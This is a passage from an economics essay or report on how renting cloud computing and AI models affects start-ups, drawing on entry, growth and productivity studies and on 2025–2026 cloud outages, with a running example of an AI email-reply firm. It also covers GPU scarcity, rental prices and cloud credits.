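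Selection doesn't seem to fully explain the productivity gains. When Jin and McElheran compared each young plant with itself over time, which removes fixed differences in quality, the gain was about the same size. They also predicted each plant's outsourcing from the number of data-hosting businesses in its county, which the plant doesn't control. The gain estimated this way was more than fifty times larger, which is hard to believe as an average effect and may reflect a few plants that were unusually sensitive to having a supplier nearby.

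The data don't separate cloud services from older kinds of outsourcing. The gains for young plants appear only after 2009, when cloud services had become good enough for ordinary companies, but this is circumstantial evidence that the cloud caused them. The typical young plant was also very different from a software start-up. It had about 69 employees and $30 million in sales, and about 70% of the plants belonged to companies with several plants.

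DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, in *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*, used direct data on cloud use by 8,251 British firms in 2008, 2013 and 2015. To separate the effects of cloud use from differences in firm quality, they used the rollout of fibre broadband, which makes cloud services much more practical. Fibre reached telephone exchanges in different years, and its speed falls with distance, so beyond about a kilometre from the exchange it was little better than the old broadband. Firms had mostly chosen their premises before the rollout was announced. Their distance from an exchange and the timing of its upgrade therefore created differences in cloud use that had little to do with how good the firms were.

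Among firms that were ten years old or younger in 2008, those that adopted the cloud grew faster, by 14.3% a year in employment and 15.9% a year in sales. Older firms didn't grow in either. Over seven years, 14.3% a year compounds to about two and a half times the staff a firm would otherwise have had. This effect is surprisingly large, given that a firm counts as a cloud user even if it only rents its email. The average young firm had fewer than 20 employees, so the absolute gains are small. The method also measures the effect on firms that adopted the cloud because fibre arrived, which may be the ones with most to gain, so I trust the direction of the effect much more than its size.

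DeStefano and colleagues also left out all firms founded after 2008, because those firms might have chosen their location for its fibre. Their "young" firms therefore existed before the cloud was common, so the study can't show whether the cloud helped people start companies. Among the firms studied, 17% of young firms used the cloud, compared with 24% of older ones.

### Entry, exit and concentration

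The best industry-level evidence comes from China, where Lu and colleagues used registration records for every firm from 2007 to 2018. In 2013, foreign providers including AWS and Microsoft entered the Chinese market, domestic rivals multiplied, and the price of cloud services fell sharply. Lu and colleagues scored each of 89 industries by the share of its firms whose registered business descriptions included words such as "online" or "software" in 2012, and compared industries before and after the price drop.

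An industry one standard deviation more exposed to the cloud had 13% to 25% more new firms after 2013. Its firms were also 13% to 16% more likely to exit, relative to the earlier exit rate, and the industry became less concentrated. The Chinese government also began promoting cloud use in 2013, so the price drop may not explain all of these changes.

Higher exit rates in China are compatible with better survival among American plants because the studies measure different things. Jin and McElheran compare plants that already exist, and a plant with less money tied up in hardware may survive a bad year more easily. Lu and colleagues count all firms, including riskier ones that entered because computing was cheap and older ones that those entrants pushed out. Renting computing might help a founder's business survive longer, but the business might also face more rivals that rent.

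Lu and colleagues found a different pattern for AI. Industries where more firms mentioned terms like "machine learning" or "automation" in their registrations did not gain more new firms. Exits fell by 6% to 7%, but larger firms benefited while small ones were more likely to close, and the industries became more concentrated. The researchers attribute this to the large amounts of data and expensive specialists that AI required in those years, which are fixed costs that big firms can spread more widely. A business that rents a finished model from a developer pays for neither up front. The study covers AI before generative models, so it offers little evidence about whether small firms can build on them.

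### What has happened to AI start-ups

Newer research mostly finds more entry and smaller firms, though much of it measures how much of an industry's work AI can do and doesn't look specifically at companies selling AI products. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, scored US industries by how much of their workers' tasks people were already giving to Anthropic's Claude. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, start-up formation rose 20% more in industries with high scores than in others. New firms were about 25% smaller, but there were so many more of them that their total employment rose 7%. More of the entry happened in places with little venture capital. A growing share of the new firms sell products built on generative AI, but the 20% also includes firms that only use AI to do their own work more cheaply.

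Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, found a rise of only 6%. They count a narrower group, start-ups listed in two databases of companies likely to seek venture capital, which probably explains part of the gap. Investors with a history in exposed markets also made 7% more first investments, and these were 12% smaller. This strongly resembles what happened in 2006, but Gupta and colleagues think the cause differs. AWS cut the fixed cost of computing, while generative AI cuts the cost of labour and keeps cutting it as the company grows.

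Estimates of how much smaller start-up teams have become range from 0.8% to 25%, depending on the comparison. Kim and Koning, in *AI-Native Firms*, found that companies built around AI were 25% smaller than other start-ups of the same industry and year, with more engineers, fewer managers and similar valuations. HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* attributes that figure to nearly 2,900 companies from the start-up programme Y Combinator, and gives 12% for a much broader set of venture-backed firms. Bowen (2026), in *Leaner Startups, More Founders*, used customer data from the payroll company Gusto and found that firms founded in 2024 in AI-enabled industries had about 6% fewer staff after a year than those founded in 2023. In China, *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that new firms in areas with more AI activity had executive teams 0.8% smaller after ChatGPT's release.

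The gap between 25% and 0.8% justifies caution about one-person companies. Y Combinator picks its founders, and people who apply with an AI product may be engineers who would have kept their teams small anyway. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) bases the finding in its title on launches on Product Hunt, a site where makers announce new products. A launch there can be a weekend project, so more solo launches don't necessarily mean more solo businesses.

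Revenue per worker is the statistic that enthusiasts quote most, and it has some of the weakest evidence. The blog post *Do AI-enabled companies need fewer people?* puts it at $3.48 million for AI companies and $580,000 for traditional ones, with no clear source. Gupta and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Among start-ups founded before ChatGPT, those more exposed to AI became 20% more likely to reach the top quarter for sales, both in total and per employee. They also cut staff. A fully exposed start-up lost 8% of its employees, which implies a loss of about 2.5% for the average start-up in the sample, where AI could do 31% of the tasks.

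Even accurate figures for revenue per worker make an AI business look better off than it is, because more of its revenue goes to suppliers. The invented email firm brings in $200,000 a year per worker and has $104,000 left after paying for models, hosting and everything else. A conventional software firm with the same revenue per worker and an 80% margin would keep $160,000.

AI companies as a group have had little trouble raising money. According to Crunchbase figures repeated in the same blog post, they took $211 billion of the $425 billion that venture investors put into start-ups worldwide in 2025. Model developers probably received a large part of that $211 billion, so the total is a poor guide to how easily a small firm building on their models can raise its first round.

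Little is known yet about how long recent AI start-ups survive. Jin and McElheran note that roughly half of new American businesses fail within five years, and a company founded just after ChatGPT's release is only four years old. Gupta and colleagues follow only start-ups founded before that release. If the pattern after 2006 holds, easier entry will bring more failures, and some of the AI firms in today's entry figures will prove to be cheap experiments that ended quickly.

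### When every answer costs money

The older results should apply best to the decision to start a business. Renting a model spares a founder a far larger fixed cost than renting servers did, since almost no new firm can train a competitive model. By the reasoning in Ewens and colleagues' example, that should make many more long shots worth trying, and the entry figures since 2022 fit this.

The trial can cost more than the rent alone, though. Suppose the product in the rent-or-buy example also calls a model, and its testers use it as heavily as the email firm's customers do, at $15 each per month. With 200 testers who don't pay, a six-month trial costs $48,000 instead of $30,000. With 1,000, it costs $120,000, as much as buying the servers. A conventional web company could usually let many people use its product for free and work out how to charge them later, because each extra user cost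 it almost nothing. An AI business that does the same has to pay for every user's model calls before it has any revenue.

Growth doesn't reduce the model bill's share of revenue much either. Without a volume discount, the email firm's bill is 30% of revenue at both 1,000 and 100,000 users. The studies of AWS and of British firms describe companies that could grow without this cost on each sale, so their growth figures are probably too optimistic for a firm whose main input is inference. The size of the overestimate depends on model prices, and a firm that rents benefits whenever a developer cuts them.

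It is also harder for an AI business to stop renting, as Dropbox did. Dropbox could buy the same kind of servers it had been renting, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell copies of their leading models. An AI business that wants to stop paying by the token has to move to an open-weight model. If such a model could do the email firm's work on a rented GPU server costing, say, $6,000 a month, it would be cheaper than the current 1.5 cents per email once the firm handled more than 400,000 emails a month. The firm handles a million, so it would save $9,000 a month. That might not cover the salary of the engineer who keeps the server running, and the shops would have to be happy with the new model's replies.

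## Building a software firm from other companies' services

An engineer's salary can cost the email firm at least as much as it would save by running its own model, and most of a young firm's other decisions about whether to build or buy also depend on that salary. A login page or a billing system isn't especially hard to write, but someone then has to fix it at night, update it when tax rules change and deal with the consequences if it leaks customer data. A three-person firm has nobody to spare for that work.

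### What a young firm buys

Start-ups vary widely in how much they assemble from ready-made parts. Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019), in *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, used a database that detects which software components a website runs. The 1% of start-up sites with the fewest components ran about four, and the 1% with the most ran more than 110. These counts include small components as well as paid services, so start-ups pay fewer suppliers than the counts suggest.

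For the email firm, the main purchases might look like this.

| Function | Example of a supplier | What the firm loses if the service stops |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Stripe | New customers can't pay, and monthly charges go out late |
| Login | Auth0 | Shop owners can't sign in, but replies still go out |
| Email delivery | Mailgun | Replies wait in a queue |
| Database | PlanetScale | No replies, because the program can't find a shop's orders or instructions |
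| Monitoring | Datadog | Nothing visible until something else breaks |
| Testing | Optimizely | Experiments pause |
| Model access | OpenAI or Anthropic | No replies |

The firm pays $1,500 a month for card payments, but if they went down for a day, it could charge customers the next morning. The database probably costs less, but the whole product stops when it fails.

### The make-or-buy decision

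Economists have argued about whether firms should make or buy what they need since 1937, when Ronald Coase proposed that a firm buys whatever the market supplies more cheaply than the firm could make it. Later writers, especially Oliver Williamson, added that contracts can't cover every eventuality, so a supplier may take advantage of a customer that has shaped its product around that supplier. *Outsourcing IT and Technological Differentiation* (Impink, 2022) applies both ideas to software start-ups.

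Coase's comparison can be applied to the email firm's login service. Suppose the service costs $0.30 per user per month and an engineer costs $10,000 a month. Writing a replacement takes one month, and keeping it safe and working takes two days a month, or about $1,000. With 1,000 users, the firm pays $300 a month for the service, so building a replacement would cost $10,000 up front and an extra $700 a month after that. Fees grow with the number of users and upkeep mostly doesn't, so the monthly fee exceeds the cost of upkeep above about 3,300 users. With 10,000 users, the fee is $3,000 a month, and the firm would recover the cost of building in five months.

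Even then the firm might keep buying the service, because the engineer could spend that month on something customers notice. In a three-person firm, one engineer's time is a third of the labor available that month.

The loss of control is harder to measure. Impink followed about 3,400 start-ups that make web or phone apps, and could observe 873 of them both before and after they switched from running their own IT to renting a cloud platform. Compared with similar start-ups, those that switched later adopted more tools overall. Their development tools, used to write and assemble apps, became more like everyone else's, while their data-analysis tools became more varied. A stricter statistical method reduced both effects by about 40%.

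Impink explains the difference by how tightly the tools have to fit together. Development tools must work with each other and with the cloud platform underneath, so using the platform's standard set saves programmers from fixing incompatibilities. A tool that analyses visitors can run separately from the product, so a firm can choose an unusual one. Start-ups on the largest platforms standardised their development tools more, and three-quarters of the sample used AWS. The cloud supplier therefore seems to influence what its customers build with, although these are parts that users rarely see.

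It is less clear whether any of this makes a start-up more successful. Investors put more money into firms with standard development tools and unusual analytics, but this is a correlation, and better-run firms may be more likely to make both choices. Impink's evidence that products became more distinctive comes from just 193 firms that rewrote their descriptions after moving to the cloud.

Jin and McElheran suggest that outsourced IT suited young plants because it gives quick access to the latest technology, while owned IT suited older plants because it helps a business develop its own capabilities over time. A sensible rule for a software firm is therefore to buy what every rival also needs and keep what customers would miss if they switched to a rival that had copied everything else. The email firm would keep its connections to shops' order systems, its instructions to the model and its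 record of which replies shop owners corrected.

A conventional software firm buys its infrastructure and writes its own product. Nearly all AI businesses also rent the model, which provides most of what their customers pay for. Any rival can rent the same model the same day, so these businesses have to set themselves apart with what they build around it.

### Do bought tools help start-ups grow?

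A/B testing software is the best-studied of these services. It shows different versions of a page to different visitors and measures which does better. Large companies had long built such systems themselves, but products like Optimizely let any firm with a website run the same kind of experiment. That makes them a fair test of whether small firms can get the benefits of a capability by renting it.

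Koning, Hasan and Chatterji combined three sources on 35,918 technology start-ups founded between 2008 and 2013. The start-up directory Crunchbase supplied their age, funding and founders, BuiltWith recorded when each start-up's website added or removed a tool, and SimilarWeb estimated weekly page views. The data cover 173 weeks, from April 2015 to July 2018.

Start-ups that used A/B testing had 280% more page views than those that didn't, but most of that gap had nothing to do with testing. When Koning and colleagues compared each firm with itself over time, the gap fell to 46%. It fell to just under 12% when they also accounted for how many other tools the firm was using, and to 8.5% when they allowed each firm its own growth trend. The drop from 46% to 12% matters for similar studies because firms add tools in bunches as they grow, so almost any tool will look like a cause of growth if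 researchers study it alone.

The remaining effect of around 10% looks fairly solid. Among the 4,645 firms that started testing during the period, page views showed no upward trend in the year before they started, and the gain took about a year to appear. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on firms that added a library of fonts, which should do little for growth. Selection could still explain part of the effect, because hiring a good product manager may lead a firm both to start testing and to grow.

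The size of the effect is much less settled. The published version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2022), puts the improvement at 30% to 100% after a year of use, several times the earlier estimate. Page views are also not revenue, and may be a rather loose substitute for it at companies that sell to businesses.

In the working paper, firms that tested launched 9% to 18% more products. They were more likely to pass 100,000 page views in a week and also more likely to drop to zero. The successes were concentrated among older start-ups and the failures among younger ones. Firms more than about five years old gained clearly, while the youngest may have done worse. Founders who had worked at another start-up seemed to get more from testing, though the evidence is modest.

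In an average week, only about 8% of the firms used a testing tool, and fewer than 17% ever did, although Optimizely had a free plan for most of the period. Almost any firm could rent the tool, but the gains went mainly to those that already had a product people wanted and some idea of what to test. These firms predate generative AI, but the same probably applies to model access, which is just as easy to buy and to use badly.

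### Does AI coding make it cheaper to build?

AI coding tools could change the make-or-buy calculation by making software much cheaper to write. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the largest study of how these tools affect developers' output. It covers more than 100,000 developers and combines public records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tool.

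The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Comparing developers at the same point in time would have understated the effect, because many apparent non-users were privately using AI. They also ran the method on coding tools without AI, to check that it didn't show gains whenever a developer tried something new.

Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and wrote about seventeen times as many lines of code. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (finished versions for people to use).

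Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes and deciding what is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number describes how well one input can stand in for another, and anything below 1 means that the two mostly need each other. In the simplest version, with equal weights chosen here for illustration, output at one stage is

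Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code coming in and H is the human effort applied to it, both starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because the reviewers are still the same people. The researchers' full model links several such stages, and agents help at more than one of them.

For the email firm's login service, cheaper coding therefore changes less than it seems to. If AI cut the time to write a replacement from a month to two days, the firm would still spend $1,000 a month on upkeep to avoid a $300 fee, and building would still lose money below 3,300 users. If AI also halved the upkeep, that threshold would fall to about 1,700 users. For building to pay at 1,000 users, upkeep would have to drop below $300 a month, which buys little more than half a day of an engineer's time. The amount of supervision finished software needs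 matters more here than the time it takes to write, and the releases figure suggests that supervision has fallen far less than the cost of writing code.

AI may even increase upkeep for firms that build their own services. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI tools are finding more security flaws and that companies are rushing to patch them before hackers exploit them. A firm that wrote its own login service, instead of buying one that a specialist maintains, has to patch it alone, perhaps without any of its three employees having read the code closely.

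Small internal tools are better candidates for building in-house. A firm that pays for a large reporting package but uses only one screen of it might well replace it with a page that an AI agent writes in an hour, and nobody outside the firm would notice if it broke. Demirer and colleagues can't measure how common this is, because their data leave out enterprise software and software that companies write only for themselves. Firms could be shifting from buying to building these tools without it appearing in the data.

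Copying a well-known product has also become easier. In October 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office programs had appeared, and that their copyright status was unclear. Such clones threaten vendors whose customers pay mainly for the program. But much of what a business gets from Microsoft 365 is mailbox and file hosting, support, and compatibility with other people's documents, and a clone provides only part of that.

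Demirer and colleagues tracked the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, and found more new apps on most of them from mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four, and a growing share failed to find even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse, or people may be slow to discover them. The lack of growth in use suggests that cheap new software isn't yet taking many customers from established vendors. This evidence about vendors' sales is indirect, and it is weaker still for office suites, which companies buy through contracts and not from app stores.

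### When five services must all work

Buying services saves work, but the product can fail when any of several suppliers does. Suppliers often describe reliability as a percentage of time, and a service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year.

To answer a shopper, the email firm needs the mailbox provider, its server, its database, the model and the email-delivery company. If each meets a promise of 99.9% uptime and their failures are independent, all five are working about 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵), so the product is down nearly 44 hours a year.

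A product's total downtime is lower when its suppliers' failures overlap. Many suppliers rent from the same cloud provider, so one fault can stop several of them at once. Suppose a quarter of each supplier's downtime, about 2.2 hours, comes from failures of a cloud that all five use. Those hours overlap, so the product is down about 35 hours a year instead of 44. If the five only ever failed together, it would be down for less than nine.

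Shared causes of failure therefore reduce total downtime in a chain where everything must work, but they make a backup less useful. Two independent model suppliers, each down 8.8 hours a year, would both be down at the same time for about half a minute a year. If a quarter of each supplier's downtime comes from a cloud they share, they are both down for at least 2.2 hours, about 250 times as long. A firm can easily pay for a second supplier without knowing that both rent from the same cloud.

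The firm still might not do better by running its own services. If its database failed at 2 a.m., the founders might not find out until 9 a.m. Those seven hours would use up most of the 8.8 hours of downtime that a service with 99.9% uptime is allowed in a year.

### Three outages

The AWS failure of October 2025 began with a mistake in an address list. DynamoDB is an AWS database service, and other programs find it by looking up its network address. Two copies of an automated program were updating the list at once. The slower copy overwrote the new list with an old one, and the faster copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date. That left no address, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, and the automation couldn't repair the list.

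AWS fixed the addresses in under three hours, but the effects lasted about fourteen and a half, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19 until 2:20 p.m. the next day, because other AWS systems in the Northern Virginia region relied on the database. The system that starts new servers had lost track of its machines and then failed under the backlog during recovery. Servers that were already running stayed up, but companies that needed more capacity that morning couldn't add it. A small firm with one steady server and a different database might have noticed little.

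The damage also reached customers who had put nothing in Virginia. Some users of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, couldn't run queries in any region for about an hour and a half because a defect made the service check their credentials in Virginia. For almost three hours, customers couldn't open a support case either. Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging app Signal was out for hours. CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* puts the potential losses from the AWS outage in the hundreds of millions of dollars. That article mainly covers a failure at Microsoft's cloud a week later, which affected an airline, an airport and a large telecommunications company.

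Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and blocking attacks. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that its software uses to spot bots. The file exceeded a fixed limit, and the software crashed on machines across the network. Cloudflare (2025) called it the company's worst outage since 2019 and reported that most traffic was flowing again after about three hours and everything was normal after nearly six. The outage disrupted thousands of sites, including X, according to CyberInsider's *Cloudflare blames Bot Management system for yesterday's widespread outage* (2025).

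During Cloudflare's outage, most customers couldn't log in to change their settings and route around the problem, because the login page used Cloudflare's own bot check, which was down too. AWS customers also had trouble signing in during the first hour and a half of the October outage. A firm that plans to switch suppliers in an emergency should check whether the switch depends on the supplier that has failed.

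The Microsoft outage of November 2026 is the one that would have hurt the email firm most. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, it lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, and most users couldn't reach their mailboxes through Outlook or through the APIs that outside software uses. For shops with Microsoft mailboxes, the assistant couldn't have read new email for almost 24 hours, even with its model and database running normally. It would then have faced a day's backlog, including many questions about parcels that had since arrived.

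Microsoft (2026) traced the Microsoft 365 outage to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that direct traffic to mailboxes. Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat service Teams had moved onto the same servers, and North America was at its daily peak. Microsoft could normally have handled all three together. With the defect, servers stopped responding, and the system automatically moved their traffic elsewhere. A containment system also failed (Endicott, 2026, *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*). The defect had arrived in a July update, and the outage reached 74 countries (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) puts the number of affected users in the millions.

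A service that suffered only this outage in a year would have been available 99.7% of the time. With only the AWS failure, the figure would be about 99.8%. A single outage can therefore use up two or three years of the downtime that 99.9% availability allows, and an average gives little indication of when one will happen.

Independent outages sometimes happen close together by chance. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies also had problems in the week of the Microsoft failure, but Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the Trump administration saw no sign of a link. During Cloudflare's outage, its engineers suspected an attack partly because the company's status page went down at the same time. The page ran entirely on other companies' systems, and its failure turned out to be a coincidence.

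### Retired models, new terms and small refunds

An outage ends, and the firm's product works as it did before. A supplier's decision can be permanent.

Model developers retire old models, and requests to those models then fail. A company can often still run a database program it installed ten years ago, at some risk, but it has no copy of a model it rents. The email firm would have to move to a newer model, which may respond differently to the same instructions. Checking 2,000 sample replies at a minute each would take the firm more than four working days, and the developer sets the deadline. A business that fine-tuned the retired model also loses that fine-tuning. Firms that run an open-weight model on machines they control have the files and can keep using the old version for as long as they like.

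Providers discontinue other tools as well as models. Google had about a fifth of the A/B testing market in Koning and colleagues' data, and closed its product, Google Optimize, in 2023.

Price changes can be just as abrupt. Optimizely dropped its free plan in December 2017, and hundreds of the start-ups in the same data stopped using it. Largely for that reason, the share of start-ups running any testing tool was lower at the end of the study (6%) than at the start (8%). Those start-ups could leave because testing was optional, but a business can't drop its AI model in the same way. OpenAI's planned price rise for its fastest service would double the bill of a business that needs that speed. If the email firm spent all of its $15,000 on that service, the increase would cut its margin from 52% to 22%.

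Suppliers' terms also usually allow them to suspend an account, often at short notice, for unpaid bills, suspected fraud or use that breaks their rules. A firm that resells a service is especially exposed, because all its customers' requests typically go through one account. If one shop's emails break the model developer's rules, the developer may act against the account that serves the other 999. An email-delivery company may do the same if one shop sends spam. Some suppliers have also cut off customers that compete with them, which raises questions of competition law as well as contract law.

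The firm has little legal protection against most of this. Under standard cloud contracts, the supplier usually promises a certain level of availability and credits the customer's next bill if it falls short. The contracts usually exclude lost profits and cap the supplier's other liability at roughly what the customer paid over an earlier period, often a year.

If the email firm's host is down for a day and owes a 10% credit, the firm gets $500 off its $5,000 bill. Refunding its own users for that day would cost $1,667, and losing 50 of them would cut its revenue by $2,500 a month. A larger customer could try to negotiate better terms, but a firm that accepted standard terms online can't. It may also have promised its own customers more than its suppliers promised it.

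Microsoft's plans for repairs after the November outage aren't binding either. The work runs into 2027, some of it has no date, and the legal notice at the front of Microsoft's report states that the document is not a commitment. The email firm is in an even weaker position than Microsoft's customers because it pays Microsoft nothing for access to the mailboxes. Any credit for the lost day would go to the shops.

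## Who gets scarce computing power and the strongest models

A small customer gets a little money back when a service it pays for fails, but nothing when the provider has no computing power left to sell it. In July 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company would spend $220 billion on equipment and buildings that year and still not have enough capacity to meet demand (Fortune, 2026). By October customers had booked AWS's capacity for the rest of the year and most of 2027, according to *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026).

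Providers respond to scarce computing power partly by raising prices and partly by rationing, which means deciding who goes first by some rule other than today's price. The neocloud Nebius, for example, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPU models by 17% to 21% on 1 October, according to Scott (2026). The email firm rents one ordinary server, so a GPU shortage would hardly affect that rental. It would affect the firm mainly through its model developer, which needs GPUs for every reply.

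### How providers ration

The main tool is reserved capacity. A customer pays for a fixed number of GPUs around the clock, and the provider holds them for that customer alone. On-demand customers pay by the hour and share whatever remains. Reservations usually cost less per hour, but they save money only for customers that use the GPUs for enough of the day. Suppose a GPU costs $4 an hour on demand and $2.80 reserved. The reservation costs $67.20 a day, so a customer would need to use the GPU for about 17 hours a day to save money. The email firm's shoppers mostly write in the daytime, so the firm might need only 12 hours and pay $48 on demand. A company with customers on three continents can use the same GPU day and night.

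Reservations for AI computing can also run for years. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracks GPU rental prices for terms of up to five years. Even at $2.74 an hour each, a typical October price for Nvidia's older H100 chip, eight GPUs cost about $960,000 over five years. The email firm would need three years to earn that much after paying its suppliers, even if it paid no salaries. Providers have a sound reason to prefer long contracts. They pay for data centres long before the revenue arrives, and AI chips depreciate quickly, as Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. A customer can take on part of that risk by signing a five-year contract, but only if the provider believes the customer will last that long.

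The three largest cloud providers had a combined backlog of $1.4 trillion in signed contracts in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Is cloud growth peaking?* Not all of it is for AI computing, since Microsoft's $627 billion includes Office 365 and LinkedIn (Tunguz, 2026).

Usage limits matter more to a firm that buys by the token. Model developers cap how many tokens an account can send per minute, and usually raise the cap as the account spends more. If a fifth of the email firm's 33,000 daily emails arrive in the busiest hour, the firm has to send about 550,000 input tokens a minute. A limit of 600,000, shared by all 1,000 shops, would just cover that. After the day-long Microsoft outage of November 2026, the firm would have needed nearly six hours to clear its backlog under the same limit.

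Some developers let customers pay more for priority, so that their requests are answered faster or more reliably. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for its fastest service. If the email firm ran every reply through it, its model bill would rise to $45,000 a month and the firm would lose $4,000. Priority pricing favours uses that earn a lot per token, not necessarily large companies. A two-person firm that checks merger contracts could afford the fast service more easily than a large retailer answering questions about parcels.

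When providers don't sell places in the queue for computing power, their sales staff decide who goes first, and they know their biggest customers best. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis compared renting a cluster of GPUs to "trying to buy drugs". The firm also helps AI labs find GPUs to rent, so its staff know the market firsthand but also make money because GPUs are hard to find.

The biggest buyers don't always get scarce computing power first. In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that "four customers who buy a lot of capacity" do not make a business and that he wants many smaller ones, though he would still take large deals at the right price (Millward 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that Microsoft executives told Business Insider the company serves its own Copilot assistant before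 Azure customers when computing runs short.

Buying by the token protects a small firm from much of this. The model developer signs the long contracts and sells use of its models at a public price. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and the email firm can use some of that computing power for 1.5 cents. The protection lasts only while the developer has enough computing power for all its customers. In April, *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) reported that the shortage was causing outages at Anthropic and had led OpenAI to cancel products. Tunguz, who invests in start-ups, expected access to infrastructure to decide which of them could use the strongest models.

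### Chip prices and capacity in late 2026

All three of the largest cloud providers reported shortages in 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in April that cloud revenue would have been higher if the company could have met demand. In July, Foley (2026) concluded from Microsoft's results that its customers should expect constraints to continue. Amazon's Andy Jassy was still describing a shortage at the end of October. AWS was then installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, and customers were taking the capacity almost as quickly (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). These executives had a reason to emphasize strong demand, because they were also justifying enormous spending to their shareholders.

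Rental prices can help check those statements, although the measures differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of what neocloud customers paid with the median of 36 advertised prices. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices at 75 providers. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied prices for two Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H100.

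| Chips | Measure | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100, mid-October | Paid, EconoTimes | $2.74 |
| H100, mid-October | Advertised, EconoTimes | $3.53 |
| Chips from 2024 or later, November | Posted median, Sarı | $5.45 |
| Chips from 2020 to 2023, November | Posted median, Sarı | $1.60 |
| Older chips, November | Posted median, Sarı | $1.06 |
| B200, 28 November | Implied, EconoTimes | $9.52 |
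| B300, 28 November | Implied, EconoTimes | $10.85 |

Buyers paid 22% less for an H100 than sellers advertised. A firm that rents one GPU from a web page pays the advertised price, but one that negotiates for hundreds probably pays less. Sarı's median for the newest chips is much lower than EconoTimes' figures, partly because it includes the RTX 5090, a gaming card.

The shortage seems to be mostly in new chips. The median price for Sarı's newest group rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 two years later, while the middle group rose by only 25 cents and the oldest fell. The listings change from month to month, so part of the rise may come from expensive new models joining the newest group. Still, businesses that can do their work on four-year-old GPUs have had a much easier time than those that need newer ones.

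Evidence of scarcity became mixed in the last weeks of November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. Days later, the same publication's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had reserved but didn't need. But EconoTimes' figures for the week to 28 November showed prices rising for the B200, H100 and H200 and falling only for the B300.

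Both accounts could be accurate, because companies can book capacity they don't use. Fear of a shortage gives every well-funded company a reason to reserve more than it needs, which makes the shortage worse for everyone else. When those companies decide they have too much, the extra servers return to the market through brokers. That would help a small firm looking for GPUs, although a start-up subletting its servers may be less dependable than a cloud provider.

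### Credits and investments that return as cloud spending

Start-ups can also get free computing for a limited time through cloud credits, which a provider deducts from their bills. In 2025 Google's start-up programme advertised up to $350,000 over two years for AI start-ups with venture funding, and about $2,000 for start-ups without it. AWS advertised up to $100,000 for start-ups nominated by an approved investor or accelerator, and $1,000 for founders who applied alone. Start-ups usually don't have to commit to any spending in return, but they can use the credits only on that provider's services and lose whatever remains when the credits expire.

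Suppose the email firm had an investor and received $100,000 in credits that covered both its hosting and a model it used through the same cloud. Those bills come to $20,000 a month, so the credits would last five months. Until they ran out, the firm would keep $46,000 of its $50,000 monthly revenue, a 92% margin that would then drop to 52%. The greater danger is that the firm would set its prices too low during those five months. If it charged $20 per user instead of $50, it would keep $16,900 a month while the credits lasted and lose $3,100 a month afterwards.

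Without an investor, the firm would receive about $1,000, which covers six days of hosting. Credits therefore widen the gap between funded and unfunded founders at the stage when renting is supposed to narrow it. For a funded firm, they make it cheaper to try an idea with a low chance of success, as one would expect from the studies of AWS in the previous decade.

Model developers get a much larger version of the same bargain. A cloud provider invests in the developer, and the developer agrees to spend a large sum on that provider's cloud. If the provider invests $100 million and the developer commits $80 million of it to the provider's services, only $20 million is left for salaries and other expenses. If another cloud would have sold the same computing for 20% less, the commitment also costs the developer $16 million. The developer may still accept gladly if nobody else will sell it enough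 GPUs.

These deals also make the industry's revenue harder to interpret, because the provider records the $80 million as sales even though it supplied the money. Cen and colleagues look for such loops in their map of the industry and note that a loop can be a sign of either a healthy industry that sustains itself or circular financing that inflates market values.

### The partnerships that the FTC studied

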